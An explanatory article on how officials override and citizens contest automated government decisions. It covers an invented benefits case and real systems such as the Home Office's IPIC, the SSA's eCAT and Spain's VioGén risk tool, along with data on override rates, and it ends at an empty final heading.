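# Contesting automated decisions in public administration: overrides by officials and challenges by citizens

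## What an automated government decision is and who can dispute it

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or shapes a government decision about a person, using fixed rules or statistical prediction. Governments use these systems to calculate benefits, estimate risks, flag claims that may be fraudulent and sort applications. The output is what the system produces for one case, which may be a sum of money, a score, a recommendation, a warning or the final decision. Two groups dispute outputs. Caseworkers, the officials who handle individual cases, can sometimes override an output, which means deciding the case differently. People affected by the decision can ask the agency to look again, appeal to a tribunal, go to court or campaign against the system.

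Software often does only part of the work in an automated government decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, lists five roles for it: making the decision, making an interim assessment, recommending a decision to an official, guiding the official through the facts and the law, and automating some of the fact-finding. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) mapped the systems in the Australian state of New South Wales. State departments and agencies reported 136 of them, about a third still planned, in development or on trial. Full automation was rare. In most of the systems that the researchers followed up, a person had to act before a decision took effect, or could step in. The agencies supplied those answers themselves, and nobody tested how much an output influences the official who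 reads it.

### Calculations, scores and flags

Programmers or policy staff build a system that calculates entitlements by turning the conditions in a statute into code. The code uses a claimant's income, rent and household to produce an amount or a yes-or-no answer. One Dutch city uses such a tool, Avola, to assess who qualifies for welfare. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, describe it as a business rule engine, a program that stores legal rules and applies them to a case. Legal experts check the coded rules, and caseworkers see the result before making their own decisions.

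Other systems estimate something that nobody can look up. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, gives families a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates from past cases how much weight to give each fact (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*). A high score is a reason to look more closely at a family, but it doesn't establish that abuse or neglect has happened.

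A flag is narrower still, because it only selects people for a check. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an advance on their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the tool, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of these requests before any money is paid. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high-risk over three years. That figure excludes people whom the model flagged and an official then cleared. These people have no refusal to appeal against, and they can complain about the check and the wait only if they learn that there was a check.

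What an output does and how its designers arrived at it are separate questions. A flag can come from a hand-written rule (check every claim with three changes of address in a year) as easily as from machine learning. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems by their inner workings, into five classes:

- hand-coded systems, whose rules people wrote;
- glass-box systems, which learned their logic from data but which experts can still read;
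- black-box systems, which even experts can't read;
- general-purpose systems such as large language models, usually trained by an outside company for no one task;
- agentic systems, which carry out sequences of actions on their own.

The type of system affects how people can challenge a decision. A lawyer can check a hand-coded rule against the statute, but with a black-box model an expert can only enter cases and observe the outputs.

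Many of the systems people have contested use no machine learning, such as Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which determine eligibility for public benefits. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, Rystrøm and colleagues report that these systems typically failed because people coded the rules wrongly or distorted the policy while coding it. Correctly coded rules can also do harm. For example, a rule that refuses benefits to anyone continuously out of work for more than six months looks neutral but could exclude women on maternity leave.

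Estimates of how common fixed rules are differ. In New South Wales, the most common technology was structured decision-making, which takes an official through set steps. It appeared in 45 of the 99 state systems that Weatherall and colleagues could classify. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the tools on the UK government's public register of algorithmic tools are rule-based classification systems. The figures are not really comparable, because the Australian survey covered any kind of automation, with or without AI, and rule-based classification is only one form that a fixed rule can take. Machine learning can also be less common than its publicity suggests. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one machine-learning model in use at DWP, with four more in development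 and testing.

Researchers also confuse these kinds of system. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in government and found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate the research but studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

### One claim, from payroll record to court

In an invented case, Ruth Hanley cleans offices and earns 800 a month. Her country's law gives someone in her position 700 a month, minus half of any earnings above 200, so she should receive 700 − 0.5 × (800 − 200) = 400. In April her employer's payroll office files the same payment twice, so the benefits agency's record shows earnings of 1,600.

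Ruth could object to the record immediately if she knew about it. But people usually know only the information they have supplied themselves, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, and Ruth never handles the payroll data. Her employer or whichever office keeps the record can correct the entry.

The formula now gives 700 − 0.5 × (1,600 − 200) = 0. The software has worked as its designers intended. The sudden doubling of her earnings also triggers a flag that queues her claim for a fraud check. Nobody outside the agency has seen any of this, so only staff can object for now. A programmer who notices that the system lets duplicates through could change the code, which would also change the result for every other claimant with the same problem.

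Next a caseworker opens the file and finds a nil award beside a fraud flag. If the agency gives her discretion, meaning room to choose between outcomes, and the software lets her use it, she can ring the employer and override the output. Caseworkers in the Dutch city keep that power. Some systems involve no official at all, such as the online service that registers births in New South Wales. European law attaches extra rights to decisions that are "solely automated", so the caseworker's involvement also matters legally. It makes the eventual decision harder to dispute too, since an official can misuse a sound output or make up for a bad one. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that once a human has the last word, the person affected needs to know how that human used the output, as well as how the software produced it.

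The agency then writes to tell Ruth that her award is nil because her earnings are too high, and that she has a month to object. For most claimants, a notice like this is the first sign that there is anything to dispute. The notice may not mention the software. Weatherall and colleagues found that people in New South Wales don't always learn that an automated system played a part in their case. The letter may not mention the flag either, in which case Ruth would notice only a delay.

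She sends in her payslips and asks for an internal review, in which a different official at the same agency reconsiders the decision. The reviewer can replace nil with 400, but works under the agency's instructions. If those instructions treat the payroll record as final, the reviewer has to apply the formula to 1,600 again, and the result is still nil.

So Ruth appeals to an independent tribunal. Such tribunals carry out merits review, which means they can normally replace the agency's decision with a better one. The tribunal can read the payslips, find that she earned 800 and award her 400. It can't award 500 on the ground that nobody can live on 400, because the legislature wrote the formula.

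In judicial review, by contrast, a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully, not what the best decision would have been. The dispute is now about whether the statute allows the instruction to treat payroll records as final. Depending on the country, Ruth or a welfare rights group may bring the case. If the agency loses, the court will normally set the instruction aside and send her claim back for a new decision. This also helps other claimants with duplicated payments, including those who never complained.

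Some objections are made outside this sequence of steps. An ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints against government, can often look at a whole system. The NSW Ombudsman's *Automated decision making systems* covers complaints about improper design as well as improper use. De Troya and colleagues write that municipal ombudsmen in the Netherlands report to the city council and that the municipality has to cooperate with their investigations. Civil society groups have no such authority and rely on research, publicity and pressure. Other watchdogs have narrower remits, such as the UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living there. It asked DWP about possible discrimination against certain nationalities in how benefit advances were processed. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*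 (2026) records the outcome as no further action.

How far a correction reaches therefore depends on who hears the objection. A reviewer or a tribunal can correct Ruth's award without stopping the duplicates from coming in. A programmer or a court can change the result for everyone, but neither is likely to act on one claimant's letter.

### Contestation, recourse, explanation and evasion

Ruth could respond to the notice in several ways that are easily confused. If she insists that she earned 800 and that the decision is wrong, she is contesting it. Contestation is any explicit challenge to an output, a decision or a whole system, addressed to someone who can change it. If 1,600 were correct and she cut her hours so that next month's claim would succeed, that would be recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a new decision while the first one stands. She could also ask for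 an explanation, which would tell her why the agency decided as it did, here because the award runs out once earnings reach 1,600. If she asks her employer to pay part of her wages in cash so that less shows up in the record, she is evading the system, because she gets round it without demanding that anyone change it.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, in which a person assumes that the decision is valid, from contestation, in which the person assumes that it may be wrong. Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative and concerns a future decision, whereas contestation is adversarial and concerns a past one.

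Recourse and contestation also call for different information. Recourse needs facts that a person can change, such as hours or savings. Someone who suspects discrimination wants to know what would have happened if her race, sex or age, which she can't change, had been different. Many "if only" statements are true of any one decision, so an agency that chooses which to disclose can pick the ones that suit it. Huang and Grote take this risk seriously because an institution may not want its errors found. Advice on recourse can also be unfair, as when Ruth is told to work less although her record is false because of a clerk's mistake.

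Explanation is the response most often mistaken for contestation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She has been told something true and still can't verify the score, test an alternative or produce evidence against it. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail:

1. The person doesn't know why the decision went against her.
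2. She knows why, but can't check it.
3. She has evidence and nowhere to take it.
4. She has somewhere to take it, but the reviewer has no clear standards to apply.
5. She wins and nobody corrects anything.

An explanation deals with the first. Ruth is better placed than most because she can do the sum herself and has payslips to prove the input wrong, while a family with a high risk score can't do the calculation and has no such proof.

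It is also harder to define what makes a score or flag wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define three versions of a decision, using loans and exam cheating as examples, and their definitions apply equally well to fraud flags. Let *y* be 1 if a claimant is committing fraud and 0 if she isn't. An ideal system would flag exactly those people for whom *y* = 1, but nobody can observe *y* in advance. A realistic aim is to flag a claimant when *p*(*x*), the true probability of fraud given her true circumstances *x*, exceeds the agency's chosen threshold τ. The system in use has only an estimate of that probability, *p̂*, and a record of her circumstances, *x̃*, and it flags her when *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

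An honest claimant may therefore be flagged because her record is wrong, because the model is wrong, or because she resembles people who commit fraud, even though the record and the model are both sound. She can correct a wrong record by proving her real earnings. If she was flagged only because of the resemblance, she needs evidence about things the model leaves out. If she objects that τ is too low and the agency troubles too many honest people, she is disputing a policy, and correcting her own file won't resolve her objection.

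Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision and evidence strong enough to overturn it. Under their account of contestability, a person disputing a decision needs only enough evidence to trigger a review.

People can evade an automated system without presenting any evidence. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 contested systems, distinguishes evasion from contestation because people who evade a system make no explicit demand of an identifiable person or institution. Evasion may work well for the individual, but it leaves the agency with nothing to respond to.

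### Accountability to a forum

For public bodies, responding involves accountability, which *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole agency. Software is neither, so an official or agency has to answer for what it produces. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

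Bovens speaks of consequences instead of sanctions so as to include ombudsmen, who often secure redress even though in many countries they can't formally punish anyone. The consequences need only be possible. Publishing information isn't enough under this definition, so a public register of algorithms doesn't hold an agency to account by itself. Ruth's tribunal and court clearly qualify as forums. Internal review is a borderline case because the agency is judging its own work.

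Pi and colleagues apply the definition more loosely and treat the people who challenge a system as the forum. That seems too broad. Ruth can question and judge the agency, but someone else has to impose the consequences, so it is probably more accurate to say that she brings the agency before a forum. Bovens left open whether interest groups and client panels amount to full accountability, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction.

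The forum may then struggle to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. In Ruth's case the candidates include the clerk who filed the payment twice, the programmers who didn't screen out duplicates, the manager who made the payroll record final and the caseworker who let the output through. Courts often deal with this by holding the agency to account as a single body, which can get the decision changed without anyone establishing who was at fault.

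## How officials override a system, and what the software and the rules let them do

Ruth's caseworker can replace the nil award with 400, type in a reason and close the file. Anyone who opens the file later can see that an official disagreed with the software, and why. Officials can also depart from the software's output in less visible ways, some of which make it look in the file as if they agreed with it.

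### Ways of departing from an output

| What the caseworker does | In Ruth's case | What a later reader finds in her file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides the output and gives reasons | Replaces nil with 400 and notes the duplicate payment | The output, the new decision and the reasons |
| Changes the inputs and runs the system again | Corrects the earnings to 800, so the software produces 400 | An output and a decision that match, plus the old entry if the system keeps it |
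| Follows the output in part | Pays 400 but leaves the fraud check running | A changed award, perhaps with no comment on the flag |
| Ignores the output | Never opens the fraud flag | An unanswered flag, or nothing |
| Refers the case upward | Asks a senior colleague to decide | The colleague's decision, and the caseworker's doubts if she wrote them down |
| Objects to the system | Tells a manager that duplicates keep coming in | Nothing, though there may be an email or a fault report elsewhere |

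An agency that counts overrides by comparing decisions with the system's final output will miss cases where an official corrected the earnings figure, because the final output then matches the decision. It will also miss complaints to managers, which may matter more than anything in the case file.

Changes to a system's inputs are especially hard to judge from outside, since the same edit can correct a record or falsify it. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026), reviewed 21 case studies of automation in public agencies. In one, US child welfare caseworkers altered the scores they entered into an assessment called CANS to increase payments to foster families. They may have thought the payments were too low, but the file would show only a description of a child and a payment that matched it, with no sign that a caseworker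 objected to the formula.

An official can also formally accept an output but ignore it. Putri and Syahrina report that staff in the Portuguese employment service might accept the system's result only to justify a decision or to comply with a requirement. A log would record these cases as agreement.

Objections to the system itself can help the most people, because a change to the code affects every later case, but staff need a way to report them. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) set up several channels for users of eCAT, the software that disability examiners work through when deciding claims. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) describes an annual meeting, an online suggestion tool and a web page of temporary fixes for known faults. Examiners asked, for example, for an alert when one section recorded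 a claimant as working and another as not working.

Caseworkers elsewhere often have less say. AUTO-WELF, a research project on welfare automation in eight European countries, found that they were rarely directly involved in developing or introducing the systems they use. The project's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* recommends involving unions and professional associations in design. Unions can object without naming an individual caseworker, though usually this would be after the agency has bought the software.

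### Making disagreement harder than agreement

In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a move from street-level to screen-level bureaucracy. Street-level officials judge cases in direct contact with citizens, while screen-level officials still decide cases but within limits that a computer system sets. In the last stage, system-level bureaucracy, software makes most of the decisions, and discretion passes to the people who design it and code its rules. Screen-level officials usually keep the formal power to disagree with the system, but whether they use it depends a good deal on how much work that takes.

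Suppose accepting an output takes one minute and rejecting it takes six, because a rejection needs a written explanation. A caseworker with 40 files who accepts everything finishes in 40 minutes. If she thinks ten of the outputs are wrong and rejects them, she needs 30 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 90 minutes. A manager who counts only closed files would see that she worked more slowly, but not that she spent the extra time explaining rejections.

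There is a reasonable case for requiring written reasons only from officials who reject the system's output. These reasons discourage favouritism and can show programmers where a system fails. If every decision needed them, the same 40 files would take four hours. But wrongly accepting the output can harm a claimant as much as wrongly rejecting it, and under this rule officials don't have to justify accepting it.

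Agencies can discourage overrides in other ways. If a superior has to approve each override, the caseworker has to wait for an answer and tell her manager that the agency's software is wrong. If quality staff check only overrides, a caseworker's decision to accept a bad output is unlikely to be reviewed. Time limits add pressure, particularly where the output takes effect unless an official steps in first, an arrangement that Putri and Syahrina classify as "offloading". Rules can also restrict overrides directly, as they largely do in the Swedish employment service.

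Designers can go further and remove an option from a system's recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a risk assessment tool that recommends what to do with people in its custody. At one point the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, so officers who wanted to release someone had to go against the tool's advice. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) cites a study estimating that the change cut releases by half. ICE made the change by reconfiguring the software, without the public notice and comment that US agencies normally need for a binding rule.

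### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases its staff should act on, and how. The recommendations include removal from the country, bail conditions and access to services. IPIC applies human-written rules and does not use machine learning.

Privacy International, a campaign group in London, obtained the Home Office's training guides through freedom of information requests and used them in a complaint to the data protection regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). According to the complaint, every set of IPIC rules requires a caseworker to accept or reject the recommendation, and some versions also let her put it on hold. She doesn't have to explain accepting a recommendation, but if she rejects one, she must enter an explanation and make sure that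 the case doesn't come back into IPIC with the same recommendation.

The Home Office replied that IPIC only makes recommendations and that it encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. Even if both statements are true, rejecting a recommendation would still take more work than accepting one. The second statement also suggests that officials could quietly depart from IPIC by accepting a recommendation and then not carrying it out.

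IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years, and staff can look up whether someone accepted, rejected or held it, and on what date. An inspector could use these entries to count acceptances, but the entries give no reasons for accepting and don't show whether the caseworker read the whole file or accepted the recommendation straight away.

Caseworkers also see only part of what IPIC produces. The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) instructs managers to filter the recommendations and allocate them to work groups. "Manager" here means a level of access to the software, not necessarily seniority. A caseworker can't disagree with a recommendation, or with the absence of one, in a case that nobody has allocated to her.

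Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. This is a plausible inference from the design, but confirming it would require data on how often caseworkers reject recommendations and how often they should. Outsiders can't inspect the full design because the Home Office blacked out parts of the material it released, which the Information Commissioner's Office ruled it was entitled to do.

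A separate Home Office tool may have discouraged overrides in a different way. It advised on whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags, and it filled in parts of the review form automatically. Officials could presumably leave that text alone if they agreed with the advice, but would have had to rewrite it if they disagreed. The department began using the tool in November 2022 as a stopgap until IPIC could do the same job. It says it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a Home Office letter of May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in an individual case.

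### Avola and the caseworker's final say

The evidence on Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, is weaker. Caseworkers have the final say on eligibility, but a legal adviser from a civil society organisation suggested to de Troya and colleagues that this authority might be limited in practice. The adviser thought caseworkers might be short of time and might have to write a report justifying each disagreement with Avola, which quality assurance staff would then check.

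If that is how the city works, it combines three of the pressures described above. But the adviser was speculating from outside the municipality. The study's eight participants included the tool's product owner and people from the municipality's algorithm governance team, the ombudsman's office and civil society. None of them was a caseworker, so they could not describe from experience what happens when a caseworker disagrees with the tool.

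Public documents don't settle whether officials must justify deviating from the system's advice. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents* explains that Avola issues a report giving its advice, how it applied the rules and which data were decisive. A professional then decides, and may deviate from the advice. The Leiden region's entry in the register, *Assess assistance application*, uses much the same wording and adds that a member of staff always checks the advice. Neither entry mentions a duty to justify a deviation, but this is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because the entries are short and written for residents.

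In the same two entries, the municipality tells residents that wrong advice can only result from wrong information, because it systematically checks the calculation rules and accepts no errors in them. This could discourage overrides more than a form would, since a caseworker who believes it will look for a mistake in the applicant's data and has little reason to question the rule. Yet Rystrøm and colleagues reported that miscoded rules are among the typical failures of hand-coded benefit systems.

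Counting overrides could expose a badly coded rule. If caseworkers kept correcting Avola's advice for students who share a flat, each file would look like an exception, but a count of deviations by household type would point to the faulty rule. De Troya and colleagues found that the city they studied kept no error figures for Avola. According to the impact assessment, errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. The city does send incident reports to the contractor that built the tool, but a civil society participant couldn't tell whether these describe individual cases or are only technical logs. The people who can change the code may therefore never hear about corrections that caseworkers make repeatedly.

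### eCAT and the order of reasoning

The Social Security Administration began introducing the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) nationally in 2009, for the first decision on a claim for disability benefits. Examiners answer questions on a series of screens, and the software assembles the answers into the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of why it allowed or denied the claim. eCAT does not give examiners a recommendation that they could reject. Talbert describes the tool as mandatory for first decisions, although the agency also accepts records that examiners make in a newer case-processing system.

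The screens follow five steps, which come from SSA's regulations:

1. If the claimant is doing substantial paid work, the claim fails.
2. If the claimant has no severe medical impairment, the claim fails.
3. If the impairment meets or equals one on SSA's official list and lasts long enough, the claim succeeds.
4. If the claimant can still do a job they held before, the claim fails.
5. If the claimant can do other work that exists in the national economy, the claim fails. Otherwise it succeeds.

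The examiner stops at the first step that settles the claim. Each answer determines which questions come next. If an examiner enters that a claimant is working, eCAT opens a series of questions about the work, and if she enters that the claimant isn't, it opens different questions. A mistake in an early answer can therefore lead to a neat explanation based on the wrong questions. To get different questions, the examiner ordinarily goes back and changes the answer.

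Some examiners didn't use eCAT's steps to reach their decisions. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that only one of four offices in one state agency had received training from the eCAT team. In the other three, most examiners decided first and then filled in eCAT to match. The resulting document didn't always contain all of their reasoning, but anyone reading it later would have assumed that the examiner had worked through the steps in order.

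The fixed order does help examiners remember the issues they must address. For a second report, *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), inspectors from the SSA Office of the Inspector General reviewed 500 claims that examiners had decided without a doctor's or psychologist's signature. These examiners could choose when to refer a difficult claim to a medical consultant. The inspectors checked whether the examiners had addressed four issues required by SSA policy, such as whether the claimant's account of the symptoms is credible. They found 11 omissions in the 134 claims decided without eCAT and none in the 366 decided with it.

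But they checked only whether an examiner had addressed an issue, not whether the examiner had done so correctly. An earlier SSA study at one site had found no significant change in the quality of decisions.

Examiners using eCAT allowed 39% of the claims, compared with 50% for those working without it. The inspectors saw the lower figure as a sign of more consistent policy because it was closer to the national average of about 36%. They may be right, and the two groups of claims had similar characteristics. But the tool wasn't assigned at random, and the inspectors didn't establish which decisions were correct. The lower figure could also mean that eCAT made it harder for examiners to explain why an unusual claimant deserved to succeed.

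Talbert is concerned that the explanation leaves out any argument that the law permits but the screens have no place for. A court reviewing the case can't tell whether the examiner considered the argument and dropped it, or whether the software never offered it.

Talbert's main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT that stopped examiners from inadvertently using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to dictate a result. SSA uses the medical-vocational rules to decide whether a claimant could do other work. Some of them can dictate the result, while others only guide the examiner. The Social Security Administration (2024) instructs its staff that rule 204.00 "never directs a determination", so the software was apparently blocking a mistake rather than a lawful choice. Still, the change shows how easily the agency can alter what examiners do across the country, and the agency could remove a lawful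 option by the same method.

Appeals reduce the risk to some extent. Before going to federal court, a claimant must normally ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, who writes a separate decision, and then a review by SSA's Appeals Council. Of 52 judges and attorney advisers who answered the inspectors' questions, 36 found the examiner's explanation sufficient to follow how the examiner had decided, and four did not. Judges don't treat the explanation as binding, since in Virginia and Connecticut, where SSA had first tried eCAT, they allowed 66% of the claims they decided in 2010, not counting dismissals. But if a claimant accepts the first refusal, the examiner's explanation is the only one anyone writes.

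## How often officials depart from the output

The override rate is the share of cases in which officials depart from a system's output. Measuring it requires a record of the system's original output and the official's final decision in every case. In Ontario, Canada, correctional staff use a scored assessment, the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision (LSI-OR), to rate how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, analysed such records for 40,539 people and found that staff had overridden the risk category in 15.4% of cases.

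Officials seem to depart much less often from two Spanish tools, though the evidence is weaker. Police in most of Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers keep VioGén's risk level in 95% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending and self-harm. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* put agreement with RisCanvi at 95% "if not more".

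| Country and system | Override rate | Year | Cases counted | Direction of change | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain, VioGén | About 5% | 2014 | Not given | Not given (later rules allow only increases) | Jorge Zurita Bayona, cited by Eticas |
| Spain (Catalonia), RisCanvi | 5% or less | Undated | Not given | Not given | Official quoted by AlgorithmWatch |
| Canada (Ontario), LSI-OR | 15.4% | 2021 | 40,539 people | 94.1% upward | Orton and colleagues |

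In Ontario, staff changed the category of about 6,240 people, raising it for roughly 5,870 and lowering it for 370. Their use of overrides varied with the person's gender, race and offence, so the average rate of 15.4% may not fit any particular group. Spanish police may only raise a level, but this restriction probably doesn't explain much of the gap between the Ontario and Spanish rates. If Ontario had the same restriction and its staff otherwise behaved as they do now, its rate would fall only to 14.5%, which is still nearer to the 13% at the Swedish employment service than to either Spanish figure.

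The RisCanvi figure covers only one stage of the process. About 750 people work with the tool, and 100 of them are validators, who decide whether the information their colleagues entered fits the software's risk level. Decisions about leave and parole come later. Jordi Camps, the official who gave the estimate, said that a prisoner with a high risk level can still be let out and one with a low level can be kept in. The override rate would therefore be zero if validators accepted every level, even if the people deciding on parole disregarded many of them.

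### How VioGén scores a case

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. When a woman reports violence, a police officer interviews her, looks for other evidence and fills in a form. In the version introduced in 2019, the officer marks whether each of 35 indicators is present. These cover the history of violence, the man's behaviour, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances.

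The software gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those present:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is 1 if the officer marked the indicator as present and 0 otherwise, and *w* is its weight. The ministry keeps the current weights secret, but Eticas reproduces the cut-offs for an earlier version, 4.0. A score of up to 9.353 meant negligible risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and anything above that extreme. A woman with a score of 21 was rated low risk, and one more indicator with a weight of 1 would have moved her to medium.

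The designers set these cut-offs to miss few women in danger, to put most of the serious cases above the medium level, and to keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the resources available to protect them. A woman's level therefore depends partly on how many officers the police can spare.

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation for the risk of homicide. If it detects a high risk, the software automatically raises a negligible or low level to medium or high, according to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia study (Martínez Garay, 2025). That change is part of the output, so it doesn't count as an override, although an officer worried by the same signs might have made it by hand before 2019.

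The risk level matters because the ministry links each level to specific protection measures, according to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*. A woman at extreme risk gets round-the-clock police protection, while a woman at the lowest levels gets mainly follow-up calls. An officer who raises the level therefore commits colleagues to extra work. A commander in Seville said in a New York Times investigation carried by The Star that about 20 new cases arrive every day. The available staff could not protect every woman.

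### Raising a level and lowering it

Eticas and Martínez Garay report that under the 2019 rules officers could raise a level but not lower it. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol now in force, keeps this restriction. At the first assessment, an officer may raise the level if signs that the form's indicators don't reflect make her think the woman needs better protection. On a strict reading, an officer who thinks the software gives too little weight to a fact already on the form has no grounds for an override.

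Officers have lowered the algorithm's risk rating in at least one case. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which Spain's National High Court held the ministry liable for poorly protecting a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her at low risk, and Civil Guard officers recorded the risk as negligible without inquiring further.

This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her in 2016, about a month after she went to the police. The Star reports that her family won a verdict against the state in 2020, but attributes the negligible rating to VioGén itself. If the two accounts concern the same woman, the software's rating was too low and the officers made it worse. The officers may not have broken any rule, because the 2019 protocol came later.

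### Where the 95% figure comes from

The acceptance figure for VioGén comes from a doctoral thesis that Jorge Zurita Bayona completed in Madrid in 2014. Eticas cites the thesis, and two news reports trace the figure to a 2014 study: AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025). None of them gives the number of assessments behind it. The ministry's own handbook, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator, so he wasn't an outsider. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and he may have seen records that independent researchers couldn't get.

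Later accounts make the 2014 figure look newer than it is. The New York Times attributed it to officials in 2024. A follow-up, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents it as the newspaper's own finding, and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits it to Eticas. The officials may have checked it against recent data, but neither newspaper report includes any. The figure describes officers using a form that no longer exists, because the ministry issued new protocols in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

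Eticas also gives 95% both as the share of cases in which officers keep the automatic level and as the share of officers who choose not to change it. If every officer raised the level in one case out of 20, the first statement would be true and the second false. It would also matter for training whether all officers occasionally disagree with VioGén or a few do so often.

Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system, but the figure could also reflect officers who looked carefully and usually agreed with it. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers yet about how police use the tool.

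### The 98 homicides

The New York Times also examined a Spanish judicial agency's reports, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 of the women had a negligible or low level. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. These are reasonable objections to treating all 55 as errors by the software, and officers may also have lowered some of the levels themselves.

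When the newspaper published its investigation, 83% of women with active cases were at the two lowest levels. If the levels had nothing to do with danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed should have been there too. In fact 55 were, which suggests that VioGén does pick out some of the women in most danger, although more than half of those killed were still in the groups that get the least protection. The comparison is rough because the mix of levels has changed over the years and police protection may have prevented some killings at the higher levels.

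Sanz Gallardo mistakenly gives the number of killed women who had been assessed at the two lowest risk levels as 55 of 247. The 247 are all the women killed after a VioGén assessment between 2007 and 2024, and the ministry declined to disclose their risk levels. Using that total would lower the share at the two lowest levels from 56% to 22%.

Lobna Hemid was one of the women the software rated as low risk. She went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours told the newspaper that the police hadn't interviewed them. Officers can raise a risk level only on the basis of what they have found out, so a low override rate may partly reflect how little time police have to investigate.

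### What the 2025 protocol changed

The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025, along with a rebuilt system called VioGén-2. It abolishes the negligible risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The ministry says it removed the level because some women rated negligible later suffered serious attacks.

If there are no new incidents, police must reassess a woman at extreme risk within 72 hours, at high risk within seven days and at medium risk within 30 days. At low risk the limit is 60 days if a court has imposed measures on the man and 90 days if it hasn't. Police must also tell the woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it. Many victims interviewed for the earlier investigation hadn't known that an algorithm was used in their cases.

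Sanz Gallardo sees the reform as giving people more control over the result. Officers now have to collect more information, which may help, but the rule on overrides has hardly changed. Removing the bottom level, negligible risk, could even reduce the override rate. At the end of 2021, 45% of active cases were at that level. An officer who would once have raised such a case to low no longer needs to override the software, because it now starts at low. A fall in the rate after June 2025 won't necessarily mean that officers have become more deferential.

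### The same rate with different results

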